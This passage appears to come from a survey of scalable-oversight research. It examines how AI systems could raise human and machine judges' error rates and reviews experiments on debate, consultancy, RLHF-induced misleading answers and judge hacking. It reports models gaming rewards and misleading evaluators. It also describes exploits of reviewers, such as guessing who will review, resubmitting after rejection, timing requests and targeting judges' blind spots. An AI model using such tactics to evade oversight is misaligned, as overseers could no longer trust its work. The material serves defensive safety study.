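The interactions were more informative, because they showed differences that a single severity score for each model would have hidden. Of 90 terms pairing a model with a criterion, 30 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about nine even at a 10% significance level. The models were generally stricter than their overall severity predicted about whether a comment was dehumanising, violent or genocidal, and all of them applied the general label of hate speech more readily than predicted.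 Sachdeva and Boudol also tested whether severity depended on whom a comment attacked, and 82 of 126 terms were significant. All nine models had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, and most had a higher one for comments about gay people.

Four of the nine models also became significantly more severe when the researchers listed the same ten criteria in reverse order, with the comments unchanged. For the most affected model, the odds of choosing the next more hateful category fell by 46%, a shift of 0.6 logits. These judges were machines, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

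### Testing whether an argument changed the verdict

The same method can measure how much an adversary's argument affects human judges. The groups in the test then consist of judges who saw the same question in different forms:

1. Researchers assign judges at random to a plain group and an argued group.
2. All the judges answer a common set of anchor questions, which come without arguments.
3. Both groups then answer the target question. The plain group sees it alone, and the argued group sees it with the adversary's argument.
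4. Researchers estimate each judge's ability from the anchors and test the target question for DIF.

If the target question is 1.5 logits harder for the group shown the argument, a judge who would have erred 10% of the time without the argument will err about 33% of the time with it. Random assignment makes the two groups equal on average, so a simple comparison of error rates would also reveal an effect. Matching on ability makes the comparison more precise and can show which judges the argument misleads. If it works mainly on the most able judges, training better judges will not help much.

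Given the standard errors from the previous section, researchers would need roughly 60 to 140 judges in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-logit shift on a single question. They could use fewer judges by averaging over many questions, but the average might hide the few arguments that work best. A third group, who see an honest argument of similar length, would show whether the adversary's argument is misleading or whether judges do worse with any long argument.

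Researchers can also run the test on approvals instead of correct verdicts, which does not require knowing the right answer. If an argument makes judges of equal severity much more likely to approve, it has influenced them. But it may have led them to the right answer, so researchers still need to know that answer to count errors.

The anchors must be questions that the adversary has not affected. This is easy to arrange in an experiment if the judges answer the anchors before they see any arguments, because the arguments might tire them or make them suspicious. In ordinary oversight, an AI may have influenced any of the questions. This makes the method circular, because researchers must know how able the judges are before they can identify the questions the AI has made harder, and they need unaffected questions to estimate that ability.

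Suppose one group of judges answers 20 questions with an AI's involvement, and a similar group answers them without it. If the AI makes two of the questions one logit harder, the average difficulty rises by 0.1 logits. An analysis that matches judges on all 20 questions will treat this as a slight drop in ability, and the two affected questions will still look 0.9 logits harder than expected. If the AI makes 12 of the questions one logit harder, the apparent drop in ability is 0.6 logits. The 12 affected questions then look only 0.4 logits harder than expected and the other eight look 0.6 logits easier, so none of them reaches the ETS threshold for a large effect. If the AI makes all 20 questions one logit harder, the analysis will find no DIF, and the judges in the first group will seem less able.

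Testers often try to avoid this circularity by removing suspicious questions from the matching score and running the test again. Zwick found that this improves detection when most of the DIF runs in one direction, but can reduce it when DIF in opposite directions balances out. An adversary would mostly make questions harder, which is the favourable case. But in the example with 12 affected questions, the clean questions stand out most, so removing the ones that stand out would make matters worse. Choosing anchors automatically is not reliable either. *Analytic Selection of a Valid Subtest for DIF Analysis* tested a tool for this on simulated exams in which some questions favoured the less able group, and found it less than effective. Overseers would do better to mix in anchor questions that the AI had no part in writing, selecting or presenting.

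### When the adversary knows who will judge

Suppose Ana and Ben review an AI system's answers. Ana always approves answers with faulty statistics, and Ben always approves answers with fabricated sources. Each kind makes up 10% of the reference distribution, no answer has both faults, and Ana and Ben judge everything else correctly. Each therefore has a benign error rate of 10%. The chance that an adversary who can submit anything gets a wrong answer approved depends on how the developers use the two reviewers:

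| How the developers assign reviewers | Different blind spots | Same blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, known to the adversary | 100% | 100% |
| One reviewer, picked at random after submission | 50% | 100% |
| Both reviewers must approve | 0% | 100% |

Random assignment helps only while the adversary cannot tell who is reviewing. An AI might work this out from the time of day or the style of earlier comments. If it can resubmit after a rejection and face a fresh random draw, its chance of success rises to 75% over two attempts. Requiring both reviewers to approve removes the problem but causes more false rejections. If each reviewer independently rejected 5% of correct answers, the rule would block nearly 10% of them.

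The 0% in the table depends on the blind spots not overlapping. If they were independent, they would overlap on 1% of questions. Requiring both approvals would then cut the benign error rate from 10% to 1%, but an adversary who could find the overlap would still succeed every time. An adversary with a concentration factor K of 20 would succeed 20% of the time. The case for juries depends on the same condition, so it is useful to measure how often judges make the same mistake on the same question, as well as how often each judge errs.

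### Errors that all judges share

A mistake that every judge makes does not count as DIF, because no group finds the question harder than any other. The question looks difficult if researchers know the right answer, but if they don't, the many-facet model will count the shared error as quality. Suppose an output has a true q of −1 and an adversary's argument leads every judge to overrate it by 3 logits. The model will estimate q as 2, and the judges' agreement will make that estimate look more trustworthy. Kennedy and colleagues acknowledge that ratings can be highly reliable because several raters agree on a biased assessment.

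More elaborate models have the same limit. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) allows for questions that differ in difficulty, discrimination and how easily people can guess the answers, but it infers the consensus category, and only ground truth can show that a consensus is wrong.

A different kind of judge might at least reveal where to look, if it does not share the same errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how far this is true of people and language models. They took 3,957 questions from eight data sets, covering tasks such as spotting deception by an AI, judging whether a household robot should refuse an instruction, and checking facts. Three people answered each question without help, and the researchers took their most common answer. Compared with the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6, the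 results were:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

People and the model had similar error rates, 37.5% and 34.7%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 13% of questions instead of 22%. On held-out questions, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini. A person and a model are therefore a more varied pair than two models, but they still err on the same questions much more often than they would by chance.

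Some of this overlap may not reflect a weakness that people and models share. The data sets differ in difficulty, which produces a correlation even if errors are independent within each one. The researchers also accepted data sets with up to 10% wrong labels, and when a label is wrong, people and models who give the true answer are both marked wrong. They chose questions that models find hard, so 22% is not an estimate for ordinary work.

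Disagreements between people and models are only useful if someone can tell which is right. Choosing correctly whenever they disagreed would have raised accuracy to 78%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and type of human answer. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than always trusting the more accurate source.

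Showing people the model's suggestions made their errors overlap more with the model's. When people saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, their overall accuracy barely changed (62.5% to 61.7%). But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, which raised the share of questions that both got wrong from 22% to about 28%. With a different kind of help from Gemini, people's overall accuracy rose by two percentage points, but the share of questions that they and Gemini both got wrong rose from 23% to about 29%.

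This is close to the comparison of plain and argued questions, except that the model's suggestions were meant to help. Their effect varied widely between kinds of question. On held-out fact-finding questions, individual accuracy fell from 71% to 47% with Sonnet's suggestions, which is equivalent to about one logit of extra difficulty. On questions about when it is fair to treat groups differently, accuracy rose from 38% to 64%, about one logit in the other direction. Different people took part in each condition, and the study did not establish that they were assigned at random, so some of the difference may reflect who they were.

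## Experiments on human judges

Most experiments on human judges have tested what an adversary gains by choosing the answer or argument. The researchers pick the questions, and a human debater or an AI model tries to win the judge's approval. Hardly any experiment has let an adversary choose the questions, and the one that comes closest used a task far simpler than reviewing an AI system's work.

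### An adversary that arranges the questions

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an AI adversary to make people err on a reaction test. Participants saw 350 shapes one after another. They had to press the space bar for a common shape, which appeared 90% of the time, and do nothing for a rare one. The adversary chose when the rare shapes appeared but not how many there were.

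Training the adversary on live participants would have taken far too long, so the researchers trained it against a neural network that predicted people's responses. They fitted the network to the responses of 770 people who took the test with the shapes in random order. They then tried the trained adversary on 139 other people.

People made 11.7 errors on average when the adversary chose the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random, so the error rate rose from 2.7% to 3.3%. People pressed the bar by mistake more often late in the test, and the adversary put more of the rare shapes there, though it still spread them out. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that bunching them all at the end would have backfired, because people would then have had to stay alert only briefly.

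The error rate rose slightly, even though the adversary made neither shape more common. If a question is simply a shape, K is 1 and, under the bound Kε, the error rate should not have risen. But the chance of error on a given shape depended on when it appeared, so the bound holds only if the same shape on trial 20 and on trial 330 counts as two different questions. An AI agent that decides when to ask for approval has similar control over timing, and a test that presents questions in random order will not show how much that control can raise the error rate.

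Another experiment in the same study gives evidence on whether people's ordinary behaviour predicts their behaviour under attack. People repeatedly chose between two squares that sometimes hid a reward. The adversary tried to steer them towards one square, but had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each. A model fitted to the ordinary play of 484 people predicted that people facing the adversary would choose its target square 76.4% of the time. When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose that square 70% of the time. With no preference between the squares, the figure would be 50%, so the model predicted the direction of the effect correctly but overestimated its size by about a third.

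The adversary's success depended heavily on knowing the judge. An adversary designed to exploit a standard learning algorithm instead of people reached only 58.1% in simulation against the researchers' model of human choice. Dezfouli and colleagues also warn that a model fitted to ordinary data may be unreliable in the unusual situations an adversary seeks out. Their forecast used a detailed record of how people responded to each sequence of events, so its partial success is no reason to expect a forecast based on a single benign error rate to do as well.

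In Golub, Liang and Siniscalchi (2026), *Human or Machine?*, GPT-5 wrote exam problems in game theory, and 67 students who had taken the subject tried to tell them from problems written by professors. For one set, the researchers told GPT-5 that an expert would be trying to identify its work and that it should avoid detection. The students were right 50.9% of the time, and they most often erred by mistaking an AI problem for a human one. Because their accuracy was so close to guessing, the experiment cannot show how much GPT-5's choices raised the error rate. The researchers also picked at random which of its problems to use, so GPT-5 could not submit only its most deceptive ones.

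### Answers trained to win approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, kept the questions fixed and changed the answers. They trained small language models on rewards that imitated human approval. In one task the models answered questions about a long story and argued for their answers, and in the other they wrote programs. For each task, the researchers drew 250 questions at random and asked people to judge a model's output from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten computing or electronics students had ten minutes for each program.

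| Task and source of reward | Error rate, before and after | False acceptances, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on the same task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences between chatbots | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed, but approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. Wen and colleagues calculated false acceptances only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in false acceptances does not come from a larger number of wrong answers. Training raised the log-odds of approving a wrong answer by about 1.0 on the reading task and 0.8 on the programming task. An increase of 1.0 would raise a judge's approval rate for wrong answers from 10% to about 23%.

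In a pilot of the programming task, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the data set. The model learned to write faulty programs that passed every test the evaluators thought of. This training required information about what such evaluators usually check, but not about any individual evaluator.

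Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll doubt that ordinary training would have this effect. In their ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, they report that the training code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86–88% of cases. The reward model saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story. The language model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the reward could not favour correct answers. The original team replied that limited information was part of the design, since human evaluators have to work with it too.

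Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the training for the reading task with general preferences, using a newer model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but reward still did not rise at its expense. The cuts alone therefore do not explain the original result. The researchers did not rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected roughly a third of the problems.

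They also did not repeat the human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their criticism concerns how often ordinary training produces misleading answers. It does not undermine the finding that people approved far more wrong answers from these particular models once training had optimised them for approval. It also suggests that the problem can be expected when a model cannot find the right answer and its reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Developers would try to avoid these conditions on a reading test, but may find them hard to avoid in the kind of research that Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise.

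### Rhetoric in debates

The evaluators in that study heard only one side. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a debater could exploit a judge's biases when an opponent was also present. The researchers chose four detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI model accused the culprit and another accused the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had most often thought guilty. Each of the 369 participants judged one debate and relied on the debaters for the facts of the case.

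Every story had one neutral debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. The researchers applied four kinds of rhetoric (anchoring on early information, fallacious reasoning, jargon and greater length) to each side separately, and produced two versions of each combination. Six language models judged each manipulated debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model changed its verdict towards the manipulated side and none moved the other way; otherwise they generated a replacement. People took no part in this screening, so chance results in it cannot have inflated the effect later measured on people.

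Across all four kinds of rhetoric, manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. It therefore raised the error rate when the side accusing the innocent suspect used it, and lowered it when the other side did. The separate estimates were 7.1 points for fallacies, 7.2 for jargon, 9.2 for anchoring and 11.1 for length. None was statistically significant on its own, and there was no evidence that the four differed. The researchers had planned for only about 80 people to see each kind.

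The judges did little better than guessing. They were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when that accuser spoke second, an average of about 52%. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order. But they fixed the order within each story, with the culprit's accuser speaking first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also have arisen because the first speaker happened to have the stronger case.

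For judges near 50%, a shift of 8.6 points is about 0.35 logits. The same shift in log-odds would raise a 10% error rate to about 14%. A live opponent might have made the shift smaller. Liu and colleagues created each manipulated debate by rewriting only one side's speeches, so the other side never responded to the manipulated argument. However, the manipulating model followed written instructions, with no training against human judges and no information about the person it was trying to persuade. A model with either might have produced a larger shift.

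Recognising the manipulation may protect judges from it. The 30% of participants who correctly named the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, to avoid making participants suspicious, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

### Debate compared with a lone adviser

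Liu and colleagues varied the rhetoric inside a debate. Other experiments test whether having an opponent helps at all, usually by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 19 people, 12 of them university debaters, took turns arguing and judging. Judges answered questions about stories they could not read, except for short quotations that the debaters could reveal. They were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, judges were equally accurate with both methods.

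The researchers chose questions that most of five readers had got wrong after 45 seconds with the story, but that readers with unlimited time had all got right. This is a mild form of choosing questions by past human mistakes. However, debate judges may struggle with different questions than hurried readers do. The reported comparison is also between two ways of judging hard questions, rather than between hard and ordinary questions, so it cannot show how much this choice of questions raised the error rate.

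Michael and colleagues expect the gap between debate and consultancy to grow as the arguers become more skilled. In 46% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence, and in 52% of the mistaken consultancy verdicts, the adviser had obscured the evidence. Greater skill would make such oversights less common and such obscuring more common.

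*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) fits the first half of this prediction. According to Carro and colleagues, debates between AI models with access to a hidden text helped human judges substantially, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results. Optimising for approval made results worse with the reading models that Wen and colleagues trained. One plausible reason for the difference is that a debater has an opponent who can object, though the studies differ in many other ways.

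Carro and colleagues tested judges without a hidden text, using 100 pairs of statements they wrote about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. Each pair had one true and one false statement, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of them. The judges were non-experts, about half of whom began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Across five experiments, the researchers collected 507 human judgments.

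| Who decided, and how | Before | After the debate or advice | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, lone adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| One judge, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Majority vote, debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence, debate | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people, debate | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models, debate | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

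The gains from debate were statistically significant for single judges and for both kinds of vote. The lone adviser brought no gain. This supports debate, but less strongly than it first appears. The judges in the debate group happened to start ten points lower than those with an adviser, so they had more room to improve. The percentages imply 92 judges in one group and 80 in the other, and with groups that small, chance could easily produce the nine-point gap between their final accuracies. The 95% interval around 57.6% runs from about 47% to 67%, so single judges may have ended up no better than guessing.

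The statements were assigned, so neither debater could move the dispute to a point where the judge was weak. The results therefore concern what Carro and colleagues call "average-case rather than worst-case robustness".

### Several judges, people and machines

Voting gave the highest accuracy among people, but Carro and colleagues obtained the votes by reanalysing data from the other experiments, not from new groups of participants. Discussion after the debate barely improved accuracy. Confident verdicts were more often correct. Among single judges and discussion groups, accuracy was 61% for all verdicts and 75% for those with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, which made up just over a quarter of the total.

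A developer might therefore act only on confident verdicts. But Wen and colleagues found that training a model for human approval also made people more confident in the wrong answers they approved, so this rule could keep some of the wrong verdicts it was meant to remove.

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 verdicts from machine judges and found that debate had no consistent effect on accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this difference could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so the debates gave them little new information. The smaller models may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments.

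The researchers also instructed models to start from a true or false view of the topic, to imitate people with mistaken beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false view chose the true statement 13% of the time before a debate and 8% after it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro judges, split equally between true and false views, improved by 7 and 10 percentage points overall.

Panels of machine judges can fail to improve accuracy when the judges share a weakness. Voting did not significantly help three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and requiring them to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In discussions that did not require agreement, a copy that disagreed with the majority gave up its answer 25.8% of the time when that answer was right, but only 17.7% of the time when it was wrong. Increasing the panel from three copies to seven did not help.

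Mixed panels did better. In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and judges in the minority were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. This fits the argument that juries help only if their members have different blind spots. But the researchers also gave the judges in mixed panels different demographic descriptions, so the improvement may not come from the variety of models. They did not test voting in mixed panels.

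### Checking a model that is usually right

In most of these experiments, the AI argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. In practice, overseers more often face a model that gives its own answer and is usually right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that poor oversight of such a model is easy to mistake for good oversight.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman and colleagues, 2022), in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. On the factual questions, people took an average of 4.5 turns in successful conversations and 5.6 in unsuccessful ones. People did best when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants answered what they knew and accepted the model's answer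 to everything else.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 60% of the questions whether or not the person knows the answer. By accepting the model's answers on the rest, the person would score 30% + 0.6 × 70% = 72%. That beats both the model and the 47.5% the person could expect alone by guessing among four options on the questions they don't know. But the person catches errors only on questions they could already answer, so a model that confined its wrong answers to the other 70% would get all of them accepted. If the model were right 95% of the time, the person would add only 1.5 points to its score.

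The length of the conversations is weak evidence for this explanation, because people may talk longer about harder questions. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the study, which tested reading comprehension. Participants there could not have known the answers in advance, so the strategy would not have helped them.

Recchia and colleagues' own experiments provide better evidence. In a preliminary study with 192 people, the model alone was right on 75% of two-option questions. People who consulted it were right on significantly fewer, 69%. Those who also saw the model's arguments for both options were right on 73%.

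In the main study, 106 people spent several weeks on 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, were warned that it was usually but not always right, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions for checking its answer. The group with suggestions got 73% of questions right, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that chance could explain.

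GPT-4 answered 75% of the questions correctly, so someone who approved every answer without reading it would have matched or slightly beaten both groups in accuracy, but would also have approved all 12 wrong answers.

Research increased participants' confidence in wrong answers, though it increased their confidence in right answers more. Many treated the absence of contradicting evidence as confirmation. Experts who examined the suggested checks for the 12 wrong answers thought that only 39% would help a non-expert find the truth. The participants were not experts and were not judging live debates. Still, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten simple consultation when a leading model chose which answer to defend. The trial by Carro and colleagues does not fill this gap, because their adviser argued for an assigned answer.

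### The missing choice of questions

The studies have tested adversarial pressure on answers and arguments, but only weak or indirect pressure on the choice of questions.

| Study | Who chose the questions | Who chose the answers or arguments | Comparison | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dezfouli and colleagues | An adversary ordered a fixed set | Nobody | Random order | 2.7% → 3.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | Researchers, at random | A model trained for approval | The model before training | False acceptances up 18 to 24 points |
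| Liu and colleagues | Researchers | AI debaters, one with biasing rhetoric | Neutral debates | Up or down 8.6 points |
| Michael and colleagues | Researchers, using hurried readers' mistakes | Human debaters | A lone adviser | 26% → 16% |
| Carro and colleagues | Researchers | AI debaters | The same judges before the debate | 58.7% → 42.4% |
| Recchia and colleagues | Researchers | GPT-4, giving its own answers | No suggested checks | 26% → 27% |

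None of these experiments let an adversary search a large pool of questions for those a judge was likely to get wrong. Recchia and colleagues' data suggest that such a search could help an adversary more than anything the experiments measured. After allowing for differences between people, the log-odds that participants gave to the right answer varied between questions with a standard deviation of 0.85, which is between those of the narrow and wide pools in the earlier example. If the variation is roughly normal, the hardest of 48 questions would be about 1.9 logits harder than average. By comparison, training for approval gained Wen and colleagues' models about one logit, and the rhetoric in Liu and colleagues' debates had an effect of about 0.35 logits.

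This comparison is rough because the 0.85 describes the probabilities that people reported, not their verdicts. Some of the variation must also come from whether GPT-4's answer was right, though an adversary controls that too. If the gains from a hard question and a trained answer added up, a judge with a benign error rate of 10% would err about 67% of the time. The combined gain might be smaller, because when most judges already get a question wrong, a misleading answer can fool only the few who remain. None of these experiments varied both factors.

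These experiments also do not show whether the judges who do best on ordinary questions also do best under attack. Liu and colleagues and Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate. Dezfouli and colleagues tested the random and adversarial orders on different people, and Wen and colleagues had only 35 and 10 evaluators. Recchia and colleagues gave everyone the same 48 questions, but their participants hardly differed in accuracy. The standard deviation was 6 percentage points in one group and 4 in the other, and luck alone could produce about 6 if every person were equally able and every question equally hard. Even if these participants had also faced an adversary, such small differences in ordinary skill would have been little help in predicting how each person did.

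## Training runs against machine judges

Wen and colleagues measured human error only before and after training, because each measurement needed new verdicts from people. With a machine judge, researchers can measure error throughout training. They train a model to win a fixed judge's approval on problems with known answers, which they hide from both the model and the judge. At each stage, they compare the judge's verdicts with the known answers. The researchers choose the problems, but training shifts ν towards answers the judge approves.

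People could not supply enough verdicts for these training runs. Each run in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) used 76,800 verdicts, more than four times as many as the whole X-ray study collected. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in a blog post, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that a single attempt at a long task can be millions of tokens (word fragments) long, far too much for a person to judge quickly.

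### Reward that rises after accuracy has peaked

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in the paper of the same title, trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution by voting on it eight times, and the share of votes in favour was the reward. The model in training was slightly worse at the problems than its judge at first but soon overtook it.

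The judge's reward kept rising, but accuracy on held-out problems rose and then fell. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. In a second version, the model also played a critic that attacked each solution before the judge voted and earned the votes that the solution did not get. With this form of debate, the correlation lasted much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak.

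Debate also raised the peak slightly. Peak accuracy was 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate, and 77.30% when Kenton and colleagues rewarded the model for matching the correct answers. They define the performance gap as the difference between training on correct answers and training on the lone judge's verdicts, so the share that debate recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

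This figure measures the model's accuracy, not the judge's error. It is also imprecise because only one run used the correct answers. If that run's true peak were 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, debate would have recovered 66%. The figure also compares each method at its peak, which developers without the correct answers could not identify. For them, the more useful result is that accuracy did not collapse after the peak.

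Debate also needed a word limit on critiques to work. In early runs without one, the critic won on almost every problem, so the judge must have been rejecting many correct solutions. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar late collapse in a model trained on its own assessments. Accuracy dropped sharply while reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the correct answer for 1% of prompts prevented this, which is encouraging for any field where someone can obtain a few correct answers.

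A judge's errors may also be easier to learn than the task. When Kenton and colleagues trained on correct answers, reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones. The difference was much smaller when they trained against the machine judge. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors vary less from question to question than mathematical skill does. If so, a model could learn them from a few examples and use them on questions it has never seen.

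### Approval without better answers

A judge's approval rate can rise without any initial gain in accuracy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answer school mathematics problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning and kept its accuracy low. The model judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones, and Zhou trained it to produce more of the kind it approved. After two rounds, its approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. It approved 91% of wrong answers, up from 65%, and its overall error rate as a judge rose from about half to nearly three-quarters.

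The wrong answers themselves had become more convincing, so the rise was not only due to a more lenient judge. When Zhou froze the judge in its original state and tested it on a smaller sample, false acceptances still rose from 65% to 89%.

The effect on the approval rate was much smaller where the model was usually right, because approval can exceed accuracy by at most the share of wrong answers. When Zhou let the model reason, its accuracy before training was 84%. After training, approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 percentage points, but the judge approved 54% of the wrong answers. A developer who compared only the approval rate and accuracy would have thought the judge much more reliable than it was. In five runs with a Gemma model, training sharply increased false acceptances in three and did not increase them in two.

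Selection alone can produce the same pattern. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and select among them by its own verdicts. The model's approval rate exceeded the true success rate by 20 points when it had one program to choose from and by 59 points when it had 16, although the share of selected programs that worked barely changed (27% to 29%).

### Errors that transfer between judges

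Zhou also showed the answers from the main experiment to judges that had taken no part in training.

| Judge | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the training judge | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma unanimously | 44% | 55% |

The model had learned to exploit errors that judges from three developers shared. Requiring unanimity did not fix this. When Zhou used the unanimous verdict as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that all three judges approved rose from 41% to 73%. The false acceptance rate of the 14B judge, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

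Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, found weaker transfer. Wrong answers that had fooled a small Qwen judge were hardly more likely than usual to fool a Llama judge. Answers that had fooled larger Qwen judges raised the Llama judge's false-acceptance rate by 7% to 36% of the gap between its starting level and 100%. A mixed panel may therefore help in some cases.

When Zhou required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the submitted one, the judge approved only 1.2% of wrong answers. When merely told to recompute the answer, it still approved 72%. However, the judge must be able to solve the problem, as Qwen3-4B could for 93% of these. On the coding problems, the same rule made the smallest judge slightly worse. Overseers who cannot answer a question themselves would get little benefit from the rule.

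### Whether a better judge holds out longer

Wang trained two small models against eight judges, in 12 combinations and 42 runs. Before each run, Wang measured the judge's AUC, the chance that it scored a random right answer above a random wrong one, and set its threshold so that it approved 80% of right answers. The results for the seven judges used with the smaller model are as follows.

| Judge | AUC before training | False acceptances, before and after | Steps to halfway |
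|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 192 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 26 |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 44 |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 25 |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 39 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 19 |

The last column gives the number of training steps before the false-acceptance rate had risen halfway from its starting level to 100%. (For the best judge this is an extrapolation, since three of its four runs never got there.)

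Judges that did better on ordinary answers also tended to do better when models were trained against them. Across all 12 combinations of judge and model, the rank correlation between a judge's AUC and how far its false-acceptance rate rose towards 100% was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The true uncertainty is larger than this interval, because the combinations share judges and models. A judge's initial error rate did not predict its final one well. Three judges began with false-acceptance rates of 27–28% and ended between 76% and 89%, while the best judge's rate nearly tripled.

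Wang also tested what determines how quickly a judge's accuracy declines. Kenton and colleagues describe judge hacking as worse when the judge is weaker than the model it trains, and accuracy did decline sooner when they weakened their own judge. But that changed both the judge's quality and its lead over the model. Wang separated the two by comparing a 3B judge of the smaller model with a 7B judge of the larger one. The 3B judge had the bigger lead, so its accuracy should have declined more slowly if the lead determined the speed, but it reached the halfway point about 3.5 times sooner. A second pair showed the same pattern, but the full set of 12 was too small to be conclusive. Only one judge was smaller than the model it faced, and it solved the problems about as well as that model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overseers who are much less capable than the AI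 they oversee.

### Why an accurate judge can still fail

Lyu and colleagues found that a judge's high accuracy on a model's normal answers did not always prevent the model from learning to exploit it. On those answers, the six judges they measured averaged between 93% and 99% accuracy on right and wrong answers. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems. It exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

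The judges failed on answers with no mathematical content, which the untrained model produced only 19 times in 174,760 attempts. At that rate, about one in 9,200, a benign sample of 1,000 would probably have contained none. Wang's measure was more informative because it used the kind of plausible wrong answer that training later exploited.

Such rare answers also gave the model little to learn from. Lyu and colleagues had to plant 14 kinds of empty answer in an earlier stage of training before the model exploited any of them. In control runs without planting, the model exploited none within 300 steps.

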